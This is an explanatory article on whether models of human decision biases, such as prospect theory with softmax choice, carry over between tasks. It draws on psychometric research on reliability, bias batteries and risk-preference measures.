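# Do models of human decision-making carry over from one task to another?

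## What it means for a bias to carry over between tasks

People depart from good choices in regular ways. For instance, they overpay for long shots or turn down a favourable bet because it might lose. Psychologists and economists call such a departure a bias if it is systematic and predictable rather than random, and if it can be measured against a stated standard of good choice, such as the highest average winnings. They build mathematical models of biases, usually by fitting a formula to what people do in one task. A task is a decision problem with its own rules, options and feedback. Choosing between two gambles is a task, and each pair of gambles is an item within it.

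Suppose a computer system has a record of 200 choices between gambles, all made by one person, Ana. Based on these choices, she seems to overrate small chances and dislike losses. The system must now predict which route she will take to the airport, or which part of the cooking she will do in a kitchen she shares with a robot. These decisions don't come with stated odds or cash prizes, so it isn't obvious that the record will help. Engineers face this problem when they build machines to infer people's goals from their behaviour or to work alongside them.

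Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write that an engineer needs a model of human choice to be both accurate in the setting at hand and generalizable to new ones. They argue that theories have tended to trade one property for the other. Under expected utility theory, people pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The theory applies in any setting once the modeller knows what a person values, but people violate it. A catalogue of specific biases fits particular situations better, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one.

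### Three questions

"Does the bias carry over?" can mean at least three things.

- **Recurrence on average:** does the same bias appear in the group average in several tasks?
- **Individual consistency:** do the people who show the bias strongly in one task also show it strongly in another?
- **Transfer:** does a model fitted to one set of people, items or tasks predict choices in a set that played no part in the fitting?

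It is tempting to read an answer to one of these as an answer to the others. Take 100 people and two tasks, and suppose that 70 people show a bias in the gambling task and 70 show it in the route task. The averages are compatible with very different populations:

| Who shows the bias | If the two are independent | If the same people show both |
|---|---|---|
| In both tasks | 49 | 70 |
| In gambles only | 21 | 0 |
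| In routes only | 21 | 0 |
| In neither | 9 | 30 |

Both columns have the same group averages, so the bias recurs on average in both. In the independent case, knowing that Ana shows the bias in gambles doesn't help predict whether she shows it in routes. Of the 70 people who show it in gambles, 49 also show it in routes, and of the 30 who don't show it in gambles, 21 show it in routes. Both rates are 70%. In the other column, knowing whether she shows the bias in gambles is enough to predict with certainty whether she shows it in routes.

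Conversely, consistent individual biases don't imply an average bias in either task. If half the population is too cautious in both tasks and the other half is too bold by the same amount, each person is perfectly consistent, but the average bias in each task is zero.

A model can fail to transfer even when people keep the same ranking, because its predictions also depend on the size of each person's bias. Suppose three people will accept a coin toss that might lose them $1 only if it might win them at least $1.50, $2 and $3 respectively, and that in another task their thresholds are $1.10, $1.20 and $1.40. The ranking is the same and the correlation between the two sets of thresholds is exactly 1. But a model that keeps the old numbers will wrongly predict that the most cautious person refuses a coin toss to win $2 or lose $1 in the new task. A model can also transfer without capturing any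 individual consistency. For example, it might correctly forecast what share of drivers will avoid a risky road while predicting Ana's choice no better than a stranger's.

### Reliability, and why it limits correlations

Researchers usually test individual consistency by measuring a bias in two tasks and correlating the scores. But each score is noisy, and noise pulls the correlation towards zero.

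Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that psychologists use the word "reliable" in two senses. To an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that nearly always replicates. To someone who studies differences between people, a reliable measure is one that puts the same people in the same order each time. Reliability in what follows has this latter sense. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition:

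$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true-score variance}}{\text{true-score variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

A person's true score is the score they would get without measurement error, so true-score variance measures how much people really differ.

An invented example shows how a group can display a bias consistently even when individuals' ranks do not persist. Suppose the average bias is 10 points, people's true scores differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. Reliability is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With 30 participants, the group average lies about 17 standard errors above zero, so any laboratory would find the bias, but a second session would rank people very differently. If true scores instead differ with a standard deviation of 6, and measurement error stays the same, reliability rises to 36/45, or 0.8, while the average drops to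 about 8 standard errors above zero. Larger differences between people make them easier to rank but make the group average less precise. Hedge and colleagues conclude that the tasks experimenters value for robust effects are likely to be poor tools for telling people apart, because low variation between people contributes to both results.

Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, traces the idea of reliability, and the correction for its absence, to a paper that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 while still a graduate student. The relation is

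$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

If the true correlation between two biases is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.22. Even a true correlation of 1 would come out at only about 0.45 with these measures, so the relevant comparison for 0.22 is 0.45, not 1. Smaller correlations also take more participants to detect. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with perfect measures, but 84 with reliabilities of 0.6, which common guidelines rate as good.

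Some researchers estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) warn in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* that the result is unstable when reliabilities are low. All three inputs are estimates from a finite sample, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies their errors. For example, an observed correlation of 0.4 with estimated reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 gives a corrected value of about 1.15, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

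Rouder and colleagues also object to speaking of *the* reliability of a task, because reliability depends on how many trials each person completes. In the example with reliability 0.1, four times as many trials would cut the error variance from 9 to 2.25 and raise reliability to about 0.31. Recruiting more participants would not raise reliability; it would only give a more precise estimate of a correlation that is still too low. Reliability also depends on the population. Krajcsi notes that the same measure can be less reliable among university students, because they resemble one another more than people in a general sample of the same age do.

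A weak correlation between two tasks is therefore hard to interpret. The two biases may be largely unrelated, or they may be closely related but badly measured. To tell these cases apart, one needs to know at least how reliable each measure is.

### Prospect theory

Transfer requires a model that turns Ana's 200 choices into quantities that might apply to other tasks. Prospect theory is the classic candidate for risky choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) made two changes to expected utility theory. In their model, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point instead of valuing their final wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability.

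Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and gave both parts a form that researchers can fit to data. With one exponent for gains and losses (the original allows two), the value of an outcome x is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

and the weight on a probability p is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

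For a gamble with a single prize, the overall value is w(p) times v(x). An exponent α below 1 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. If λ = 2.25 and value is otherwise linear in money, a loss of $100 hurts as much as a gain of $225 pleases. At values of γ below 1 like the one used next, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

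Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains. A person with that γ gives a 5% chance of $100 a weight, w(0.05), of about 0.13. If value is linear in money (α = 1), the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble, is about $13, although the average payout is $5. With α at 0.88, the certainty equivalent falls to about $10, still double the average payout. A 95% chance gets a weight of only 0.79, so with α = 1 the same person would swap a 95% chance of $100 for a sure $80.

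When a gamble has several prizes, the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities. A prize's weight is w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing better). If the gamble above also had a separate 5% chance of $50, the $100 prize would keep its weight of 0.13, but the $50 prize would get w(0.10) − w(0.05), or about 0.055. That is close to its real probability, so almost all the overweighting falls on the best outcome.

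The theory also has separate weighting parameters for gains and losses, so the people who most overweight small chances of gains may not be the ones who most overweight small chances of losses, even if everyone overweights both. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that their theory implies a pattern of risk attitudes within each person's data, but not high correlations across people.

### Softmax choice and negative log-likelihood

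Prospect theory assigns values to options, but people don't choose the higher-valued option every time. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, handles this by making better options more likely without making them certain. For two options with values V_A and V_B, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta V_A}}{e^{\beta V_A} + e^{\beta V_B}}$$

The parameter β sets how strongly a person's choices depend on the difference in value between the options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option they value more. Suppose Ana values the long shot at $13 and can have a sure $10 instead. With β = 0.5 per dollar she takes the long shot about 82% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 57% of the time.

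Softmax choice and prospect theory can be combined. Ho and Griffiths make the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to the exponential of its value, whether that value comes from expected utility theory or from prospect theory. But the two models describe different kinds of imperfection. A person who makes softmax choices using correct values errs at random, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Prospect theory changes which option the person favours, and increasing β does not remove that bias.

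The size of β depends on the units used to measure value. If a researcher estimates β = 0.5 with values in dollars and reuses it in a task that counts money in cents, a difference of $3 enters the model as 300 instead of 3. The model then predicts that someone whose choices varied will almost always choose the higher-value option.

Such models output probabilities, so researchers often score them by negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, with the sign flipped. Lower scores are better. If Ana takes the long shot, a model that gave this choice a probability of 0.82 scores 0.20. A softmax model that values the same gamble at its average payout of $5 gave it a probability of only 0.08, so it scores 2.58. A model that gives each of the two options a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.69.

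A model scores worse when it is confident and wrong. If Ana faces this choice ten times and takes the long shot eight times, the prospect-theory model averages about 0.50 per choice and the average-payout model about 2.08, which is worse than guessing.

Fitting uses the same kind of score. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes it as a search in which the analyst fixes a set of permissible prediction rules and picks the one with the lowest average error on the data. For prospect theory with softmax choice, the analyst tries different values of α, λ, γ and β. A black-box model, such as a neural network with no built-in theory of choice, allows a vastly larger set of rules. A larger set increases the risk that the chosen rule fits quirks of its data, so analysts judge it on data they kept out of the fitting.

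### New people, new items, new tasks

It matters a great deal which data they keep out.

The easiest test is to fit a model to some participants' choices and have it predict the choices of other participants facing the same gambles. The model needs to capture very little about how people choose, because even a table of the share of original participants who took each gamble would do well if the new participants resemble the original ones on average. Such a test doesn't show that the model captures anything about a particular individual.

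Predicting choices on held-out items is harder, because the table has no row for a gamble that nobody has yet seen. The model needs a rule that predicts choices from prizes and probabilities, and the rule has to hold between and beyond the cases it came from. This gets harder the further a new gamble is from those cases. For a model trained on prizes of $10 to $100, choices involving a $5,000 prize are much harder to predict than choices involving a $55 prize.

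A new task is harder still because the inputs change. A network that takes prizes and probabilities as inputs can't take a road map until someone decides what on the map counts as a prize. Liang distinguishes ordinary out-of-sample testing, in which the training and test data come from the same distribution, from out-of-domain generalization, in which they come from different ones. Many tests on new people are of the ordinary kind, but a test on a new task is always out of domain. Ho and Griffiths expect machine-learning models to have difficulty even with a related domain unless the models capture the causal principles behind people's decisions.

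A theory also has to be translated before it can predict choices in a new task. Tversky and Kahneman divide choice into two phases, in which people first frame the problem and then value the framed options, and they acknowledge that no formal theory of framing is available. Suppose one route to the airport always takes Ana 20 minutes, and another takes 15 or 25 minutes with equal chance. If her reference point is her usual 20 minutes, the uncertain route offers a gain of 5 minutes or a loss of 5, and loss aversion would lead her to avoid it. If her reference point is the half hour she allowed for the trip, both times are gains and loss aversion plays no part. The same α, λ and γ, fitted to the same 200 gambles, therefore give different forecasts depending on the reference point. If a forecast fails, Ana may not be loss averse about time, or the modeller may have picked the wrong reference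 point.

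## Classic judgement biases measured in the same people

Researchers can test whether people who show one bias also tend to show others by giving the same group several bias tests. If the scores correlated strongly, some people would be more biased than others across tasks, and Ana's record of gambles would help predict how she estimates a price or judges a colleague's mistake.

The biases in these batteries come mostly from the research programme that Kahneman and Tversky began in the early 1970s. In anchoring, people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. In framing, people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. People show the sunk cost fallacy when they carry on with something because they have already paid for it, and base-rate neglect when they ignore how common something is once they have a description of a particular case. Most batteries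 also test overconfidence.

### Two tests as a participant meets them

Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, gave 163 French undergraduates an anchoring test with 12 questions. Participants first estimate a quantity, such as the number of babies born each day in France. Later the question returns with an anchor, which is the participant's own first estimate multiplied by a preset number between 0.2 and 1.8. Participants judge whether the true figure is higher or lower than the anchor, then estimate it again. With first estimate E₁, anchor A and second estimate E₂, the score is

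$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{E_2 - E_1}{A - E_1}$$

If Ana first guesses 1,000, sees an anchor of 1,800 and then guesses 1,200, she has moved a quarter of the way to the anchor and scores 0.25. Her overall score is the average across questions. Berthet discards values below 0 or above 1, which were about 13% of the total. As a result, someone whose second guesses vary at random still gets a positive average, so some of the measured anchoring may be inconsistency.

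In Berthet's base-rate test, participants read that a study included 4 men and 996 women, and that Dominique, a randomly chosen member of that study, is finishing an engineering degree and likes loud music, beer and Friday nights out with friends. They then estimate the probability that Dominique is a man. Any answer above the base rate of 0.4% counts as biased, because the description suggests a man. A participant's score is the proportion of such items on which their answer departs from the base rate in the direction the description suggests.

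This is a strict rule. If the description fits men ten times as often as women, the correct answer is 40/1,036, or about 4%, but a participant who gave that answer would fail the item. *Base-rate neglect (statistical)*, a page in an online inventory of bias tests, shows a version that asks for a choice instead. Of 1,000 people, 70 prefer *Star Wars* and 930 prefer *Love Actually*. Nikola, one of the 1,000, studies physics and plays video games, and participants choose which film is more likely to be his favourite. The correct answer is *Love Actually*, unless the description fits *Star Wars* fans more than about 13 times as often as *Love Actually* fans. A person who correctly combines the base rate with the description can therefore fail one test of base-rate neglect and pass another.

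### The claim of a general rationality factor

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists infer a general ability, or factor, behind the scores. In 1998 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published results that suggested a similar factor for rational thinking. They and Maggie Toplak later built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, describe it as 20 subtests that together take about three hours and yield an overall score, the Rationality Quotient, by analogy with IQ.

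Researchers can use an overall score without assuming that all biases have a single cause. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, write that few researchers believe in one general factor, and that Stanovich himself sorts errors by their source: failing to override an easy answer, lacking the relevant knowledge (such as the rules of probability), or having picked up habits of thought that distort reasoning. But a single factor would help most with prediction, because a modeller who had measured one bias could forecast the rest.

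According to Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, the evidence would have to show that bias measures are reliable, correlate with one another strongly enough to define one factor, and correlate moderately with intelligence. He had already helped to run such a test in *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015), which measured seven biases in 243 undergraduates: anchoring, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, sunk cost, hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as more predictable once one knows it), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

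All seven biases appeared in the group average, and all the measures except the one for hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. But how strongly a person showed one bias barely predicted how strongly they showed another. The correlations between biases were below 0.20, and Stankov puts their average at 0.06. The analysis produced two factors, but Teovanović and colleagues doubted that even those were robust.

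A correlation of 0.06 means that one score accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in the other. It is far below the 0.29 that Stankov gives as the average correlation between ordinary ability tests. If every pair of seven tests correlated at 0.29, the single weighted total that captures the most variance would account for about 39% of the variance in the seven scores. With correlations of 0.06 it would account for about 19%, compared with 14% if the tests were completely unrelated.

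Other batteries had produced similar numbers. Aczel and colleagues list average correlations of 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.16 from four earlier ones.

### Turning group experiments into personal scores

People may have a general tendency towards bias that the tests are too crude to detect. There are good reasons to doubt the tests, starting with how psychologists discovered many of the biases.

In a typical framing experiment, one group reads that a medical programme will save 200 of 600 people for certain, and another group reads that 400 of the 600 will die under the same programme. Both groups can choose a risky alternative. If more people in the second group take the risk, framing has affected the average choice. But the experiment can't measure how much framing affected each person, because nobody answered both versions. Someone who took the risk in the second group might have taken it in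 the first group too.

To give each person a score, researchers have to show everyone both versions of a question, and participants may notice that they are answering the same question twice. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which framing effects were consistently less common when the same people saw both versions. Researchers try to hide the connection by putting other questions, or a week's delay, between the two versions. For some biases, the order of the versions can also affect the answers. In tests of status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place, a participant's answer to the neutral version can become the status quo for the next one.

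Berthet and de Gardelle are less worried about transparency. They cite experiments in which biases did not shrink when each person saw both versions of a question, and evidence that participants often fail to guess what the researcher is testing. Transparency is also an odd explanation for low correlations between biases. If the same alert people spot the repeated question in every test, they should score well on all of them, which would raise the correlations.

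Scoring causes further problems. In a sunk-cost test discussed by Aczel and colleagues, Toplak and colleagues asked participants to imagine paying $6.95 for a hotel film that turns out to be dull, and then to imagine getting the same film for free. A participant who would keep watching only if they had paid is scored as biased, and one who would make the same choice in both cases is scored as correct. The description gives no score for someone who would keep watching only the free film. A participant who clicks at random has a 50% chance of being scored as correct and a 25% chance of being scored as biased.

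One gambler's-fallacy test describes Lori, who has won three times in a row on a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. Participants commit the fallacy if they think her luck must now run out. Expecting the streak to continue is the opposite error, but it also scores zero.

Many batteries contain only one such item per bias, so a moment's inattention can decide a person's score for that bias. Researchers usually check a battery with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well its items agree with one another and has a maximum of 1. But when each item tests a different bias, a low alpha could mean either that the items are noisy or that the biases are unrelated.

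### Different versions of the same test

Aczel and colleagues tried to fix the tests by rewriting items for 13 biases so that each item had one correct answer and three wrong ones that all reflected the intended bias. They set every item in a business context where the participant had to make an important decision. They wrote two versions of the battery and gave one version to each of 1,279 participants, mostly Hungarian university students. If the items measured the intended biases, the two versions should have produced the same pattern of results.

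Alpha was 0.37 for one version and 0.23 for the other. With 13 items, those values imply average correlations between items of only about 0.04 and 0.02. A four-factor model accounted for 49% of the variance in the items it kept from the first version and 39% in those it kept from the second, but the factors grouped the biases differently. Anchoring formed its own factor in the first version but shared one with base-rate neglect and relativity bias in the second.

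The rewriting might have spoiled the tests, so a second study went back to the originals. Aczel and colleagues collected three published versions of tests for each of seven biases, versions that other researchers had treated as interchangeable, and divided them among three questionnaires. Each of 527 English speakers took one questionnaire. The percentages of correct answers for five of the biases were:

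| Bias | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to sample size | 28% | 17% | 82% |
| Sunk cost | 62% | 75% | 30% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 34% | 10% | 25% |
| Base-rate neglect | 39% | 46% | 59% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 86% | 89% | 93% |

(The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.) Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the people who got the third sample-size question were much better at statistics, so the wording, the cover story or the answer format made the difference. A researcher who used the second version would conclude that most people neglect sample size, while one who used the third would conclude that most people don't.

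The factors also changed between questionnaires. Base-rate neglect grouped with sunk cost, the gambler's fallacy and sample size in the first, with the conjunction fallacy in the second, and with sunk cost again in the third, but with the opposite sign. This is weaker evidence than the table, because each questionnaire had about 176 people and one item per bias, and data that noisy can produce different factors each time even if the underlying structure is the same. Aczel and colleagues accept that the items may not share a construct or may measure it very badly. Nobody took two versions, so the study can't show whether people who fail one sunk-cost test also fail another.

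### Longer tests and more reliable scores

The obvious remedy is to ask about each bias many times. Berthet and de Gardelle found 108 studies that had measured biases in individuals, covering 41 biases and 58,808 participants. Of the 78 studies that used several items per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Berthet and de Gardelle found that most of the reported reliabilities were above the conventional standard of 0.70, but they warn that publication bias may have inflated them. Reliabilities were lower for framing and sunk cost. For sunk-cost tests, they ranged from 0.03 for a two-item test to 0.76 for the eight-item test that Teovanović and colleagues used.

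Correcting for unreliable measurement would raise the average correlation of 0.06 only slightly. The reliabilities in Teovanović and colleagues' study ranged from 0.66 for hindsight bias to 0.94 for overconfidence. If two biases each have a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.09, and an observed correlation of 0.20 to only about 0.29.

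These reliabilities, however, describe agreement among items that a person answers in the same response format, often in one sitting. Someone who is in a cautious mood, or who avoids the ends of every rating scale, will answer consistently for reasons that have little to do with the bias. Only two of the studies in the review tested people again later, and agreement tended to be lower. In one of them, framing scores had an internal consistency of 0.76 and 0.85 but a correlation of 0.45 between sessions. Correcting for a reliability of 0.5 in both measures raises an observed correlation of 0.06 to 0.12, which is still very low.

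Some studies do find a common factor. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022), ran two studies, with 253 and 210 participants, and a single factor best described the scores in both. It accounted for 12% of the variance in ten tests in the first study and 22% of the variance in seven tests in the second. The factor correlated most strongly with numeracy and with actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. Together, these two explained 61% of the factor's variance in the first study and 75% in the second. In each study, then, the part of the factor they didn't explain accounted for only about 5% of the total variance in the tests. Erceg and colleagues conclude that the tests have very little in common.

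Whether researchers find a factor also depends on which tests they include. Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, observe that earlier studies mostly combined intelligence measures with only a few bias tasks, and they suspect that the choice of one or two factors was based more on theory than on evidence. Berthet and de Gardelle report that an existing battery of six decision-making tests had supported a general factor, but the evidence for it disappeared when researchers added four more bias tests with satisfactory reliability.

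### A panel of American adults

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman questioned 845 adults from a US panel designed to be nationally representative, a group that varies more than students do. They asked the same people the same questions again about three years later. *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) covers 17 biases, including loss aversion, overconfidence, the gambler's fallacy and present bias, which is an inconsistent preference for immediate rewards.

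The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. The standard deviation of the count was about 20% of its mean, or roughly 2 biases, which is about what we would expect if the biases were unrelated and everyone had a 10-in-17 chance of showing each one. So although Stango and Zinman call this variation substantial, the raw counts are little evidence that some people are more biased in general.

The correlations are more informative because Stango and Zinman could correct them for measurement error. If errors in 2014 are unrelated to errors in 2017, a correlation between people's 2014 scores on one bias and their 2017 scores on another can't come from a lapse of attention on one day. The method in effect scales these correlations up, and does so more when scores on the same bias are weakly correlated between the two years. After correction, the average correlation between biases was 0.13, compared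 with 0.58 between four tests of cognitive skill corrected in the same way.

Biases that theory would group together were more strongly correlated, at 0.25 on average. The two forms of present bias, one about money and the other about consumption, were especially strongly related. Loss aversion, however, tended to correlate negatively with other biases and positively with cognitive skills, so Ana's dislike of losses would, if anything, be a weak reason to expect her to be less prone to other errors.

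These correlations limit how well a person's score on one bias can predict their score on another. If Ana is at the 84th percentile on one bias, the correlation is 0.13 and measurement is perfect, the best guess for her position on another bias is roughly the 55th percentile. With a correlation of 0.25, it is about the 60th.

Stango and Zinman did find structure beyond individual pairs. The 2020 version of their paper reduced 29 measures, including personality and cognitive skills, to eight factors. The published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), reduced 20 measures of biases and preferences to four factors, concerning beliefs, the quality of decisions, discounting of the future, and attitudes to risk and uncertainty. People with more biased beliefs also tended to make lower-quality decisions and to have weaker cognitive skills. The exact number of factors is not a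 firm result, since the 2020 version describes choosing it as partly an art, but neither version put all the biases on one factor.

### Separate biases or poor tests

The repeated survey also shows how noisy a short test can be. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, found that the share of biased responses barely changed between the two rounds, from 43% to 42%. Individuals were less consistent, with an average correlation of 0.33 between a person's rank on a bias in 2014 and in 2017.

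When Stango and Zinman used people's other biases to correct for error, this figure rose to about 0.80, and they conclude that the biases themselves are stable. But the correction relies on the part of each bias that other biases can predict, so it mainly shows that this shared part is stable. If most of a bias is unique to it, as the low correlations suggest, the unique part could be much less stable than the 0.80 figure suggests.

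Low test reliability is a large part of why raw correlations are so close to zero, and it makes single-item batteries nearly useless for describing individuals, but it can't be the whole reason for the low correlations. For a true correlation of 0.5 between two biases to appear as 0.06, both measures would need reliabilities of about 0.12. Teovanović and colleagues used tests with far higher internal consistency than that. Even if both tests had the US panel's reliability of 0.33, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.17. Correlations remain low with longer tests and after correction for measurement error, which suggests that the biases are mostly separate, with some modest clusters and a weak shared component that has a lot to do with numeracy and cognitive skill.

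Each named bias may still not be a single trait. Reliable scores on eight similar sunk-cost questions show that people answer that kind of question consistently, but the same people might rank differently on sunk-cost questions in another format. Aczel and colleagues found that accuracy varied between versions, which makes this a serious possibility. To rule it out, researchers would have to give the same people several reliable tests of one bias in different formats. Until they do, a modeller predicting how strongly Ana will show a bias in a new setting can't assume that her score on the same bias will carry over, and her scores on other biases will help little.

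## Attitudes to risk and loss measured in many ways

Researchers have given the same people many tests of risk preference, a person's general willingness to take risks. If this is a single trait, someone who is bold in one task should be bold in others, and Ana's choices in the 200 gambles should help predict how she insures her car.

The tests vary so much partly because researchers define risk differently. Economists usually mean how widely an option's payoffs vary, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that could do harm. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures from both traditions to the same participants in Basel and Berlin.

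### A price list, a balloon and a questionnaire

In a price list, participants compare a reference gamble with a column of alternatives. The reference gamble in the Basel–Berlin study has an even chance of winning 15 points or losing 5, so it is worth 5 points on average. In one list, every alternative has an even chance of winning 60 points or losing an amount that varies across the list from 10 to 70 points. Someone who cares only about average winnings prefers the alternative until the possible loss reaches 50 points, where the two averages are equal. Someone who switches to the reference gamble at a loss of 30 counts as more cautious.

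In the balloon task, participants aren't told the odds that a balloon will burst and have to learn them as they go. Each click pumps up a balloon on the screen and adds a point to a temporary account. Participants can bank their points at any time, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose the points for that balloon. Each of the 30 balloons bursts after 1 to 128 pumps. Participants who pump more are counted as taking more risk.

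Some questionnaires ask people whether they are generally risk-takers, and others ask about particular situations, such as how likely they would be to go white-water rafting when the river is high in spring. One widely used scale gives separate scores for investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life, because someone who climbs mountains might still keep all their savings in the bank.

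### What the Basel–Berlin study found

Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 on 39 measures, and most took about eight hours to finish. Of these measures, 22 came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk and nine from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. The other eight were reports of how often people did risky things, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the full set. The table gives the average correlations, adjusted for age, sex and study centre, and the average agreement between the two sessions.

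| | Questionnaires | Behavioural tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with reported activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with the same measure six months later | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

People's scores on the behavioural tasks matched one another hardly more closely than they matched scores on the questionnaires. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost the same as if participants had been ranked at random each time.

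They then looked for a general factor, which they called R by analogy with the g of intelligence research. Their model let R affect every measure and added seven narrower factors, each for what a particular group of measures had in common. Together the factors accounted for 31% of the variance, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions.

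R explained variation in many of the questionnaires and reported activities, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. Six of the seven narrower factors covered impulsivity and risk-taking in health, finance, recreation, traffic and work. The seventh covered choices between lotteries and was the only one that several behavioural tasks shared. So people who describe themselves as risk-takers tend to report riskier lives, with variation between domains, but people's behaviour in the balloon task is a poor guide to their self-descriptions or the risks they report taking.

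R could partly reflect self-image, because the activities are self-reported too. Someone who likes to think of themselves as daring may give daring answers throughout. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from a meta-analysis on impulsivity, which found that people's self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reports are therefore hard to dismiss as mere self-image, although impulsivity is only a related trait.

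### Prospect theory fitted to one task and then another

The same preferences can produce different choices in different tasks. For example, loss aversion affects choices in a price list with large possible losses but not in one with no losses. Using a model that separates loss aversion from the other influences on choice might therefore reveal consistency that isn't visible in the raw scores.

Several of the same researchers tested this idea on six of the behavioural tasks. Correlations between the raw scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with the highest between two kinds of price list. They then fitted prospect theory to each person's choices in three tasks: a set of price lists, a series of lotteries that adapted to earlier choices, and a card game. In the card game, players turn over cards that win points until they choose to stop or hit a card that loses points.

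A person's parameters in one task barely predicted their rank in another, with correlations no larger than about 0.12. The median loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks but only 0.43 in the card game, where the typical player seemed to care less about losses than about gains. The typical value of the exponent α, which measures how strongly people respond to larger amounts, fell from 0.62 and 0.86 in the lottery tasks to 0.10 in the card game.

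These differences are large. In a coin toss, assuming that people give the chances of winning and losing equal weight, someone with the median values from either lottery task would want to win roughly $1.60 to $1.80 for each dollar they might lose. Someone with the median values from the card game would accept a toss that wins one cent or loses tens of dollars. Nobody would expect the card players to take that bet, so the fitted values describe how people play the card game rather than how they feel about losing money in general.

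The form of the model didn't carry over well either. The researchers compared prospect theory, expected utility theory and random choice. The same model fitted best in all three tasks for only 17% of participants. That model was always prospect theory, but these participants' risk-taking was no more consistent across tasks than the other participants'.

Individual parameter estimates are noisy. A person who rejects a bet may have a high λ or may respond weakly to a large prize, and a fitting procedure can attribute the rejection to the wrong cause. The researchers report that correcting the raw scores for measurement error left the results largely unchanged, but this doesn't show how precisely they estimated each person's λ.

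### Which departures from standard theory go together

Economists have also tested whether different departures from expected utility theory occur in the same people. Dean and Ortoleva (2019), in *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, measured 11 behaviours in 190 laboratory participants. The behaviours, listed in an earlier version, *Is it All Connected?* (2015), include loss aversion, present bias, aversion to small risks and behaviour in trust games, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another.

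Loss aversion was strongly correlated with the endowment effect, which is the tendency to demand more to give up an object than one would pay to get it. Economists often explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, because selling an object means losing it. This theory correctly predicted that the two behaviours would be correlated, even though they were measured in different ways.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, was strongly correlated with a dislike of compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. An even chance of getting a ticket that wins half the time amounts to a 25% chance of winning, but some people value it less than a simple lottery with the same odds. Most measures of risk preference and time preference were also strongly correlated. Still, Dean and Ortoleva conclude that their data support only some of the attempts to explain these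 behaviours with one theory.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Econographics*, extended the approach to 21 behaviours, measured with money at stake in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The 21 measures reduced to six components, each a group of highly correlated behaviours, and Chapman and colleagues found that no common theory was compatible with all the patterns. This structure is much simpler than 21 unrelated behaviours, but far from a single tendency to depart from standard theory. The judgement biases in the previous section likewise did not reduce to a single rationality factor.

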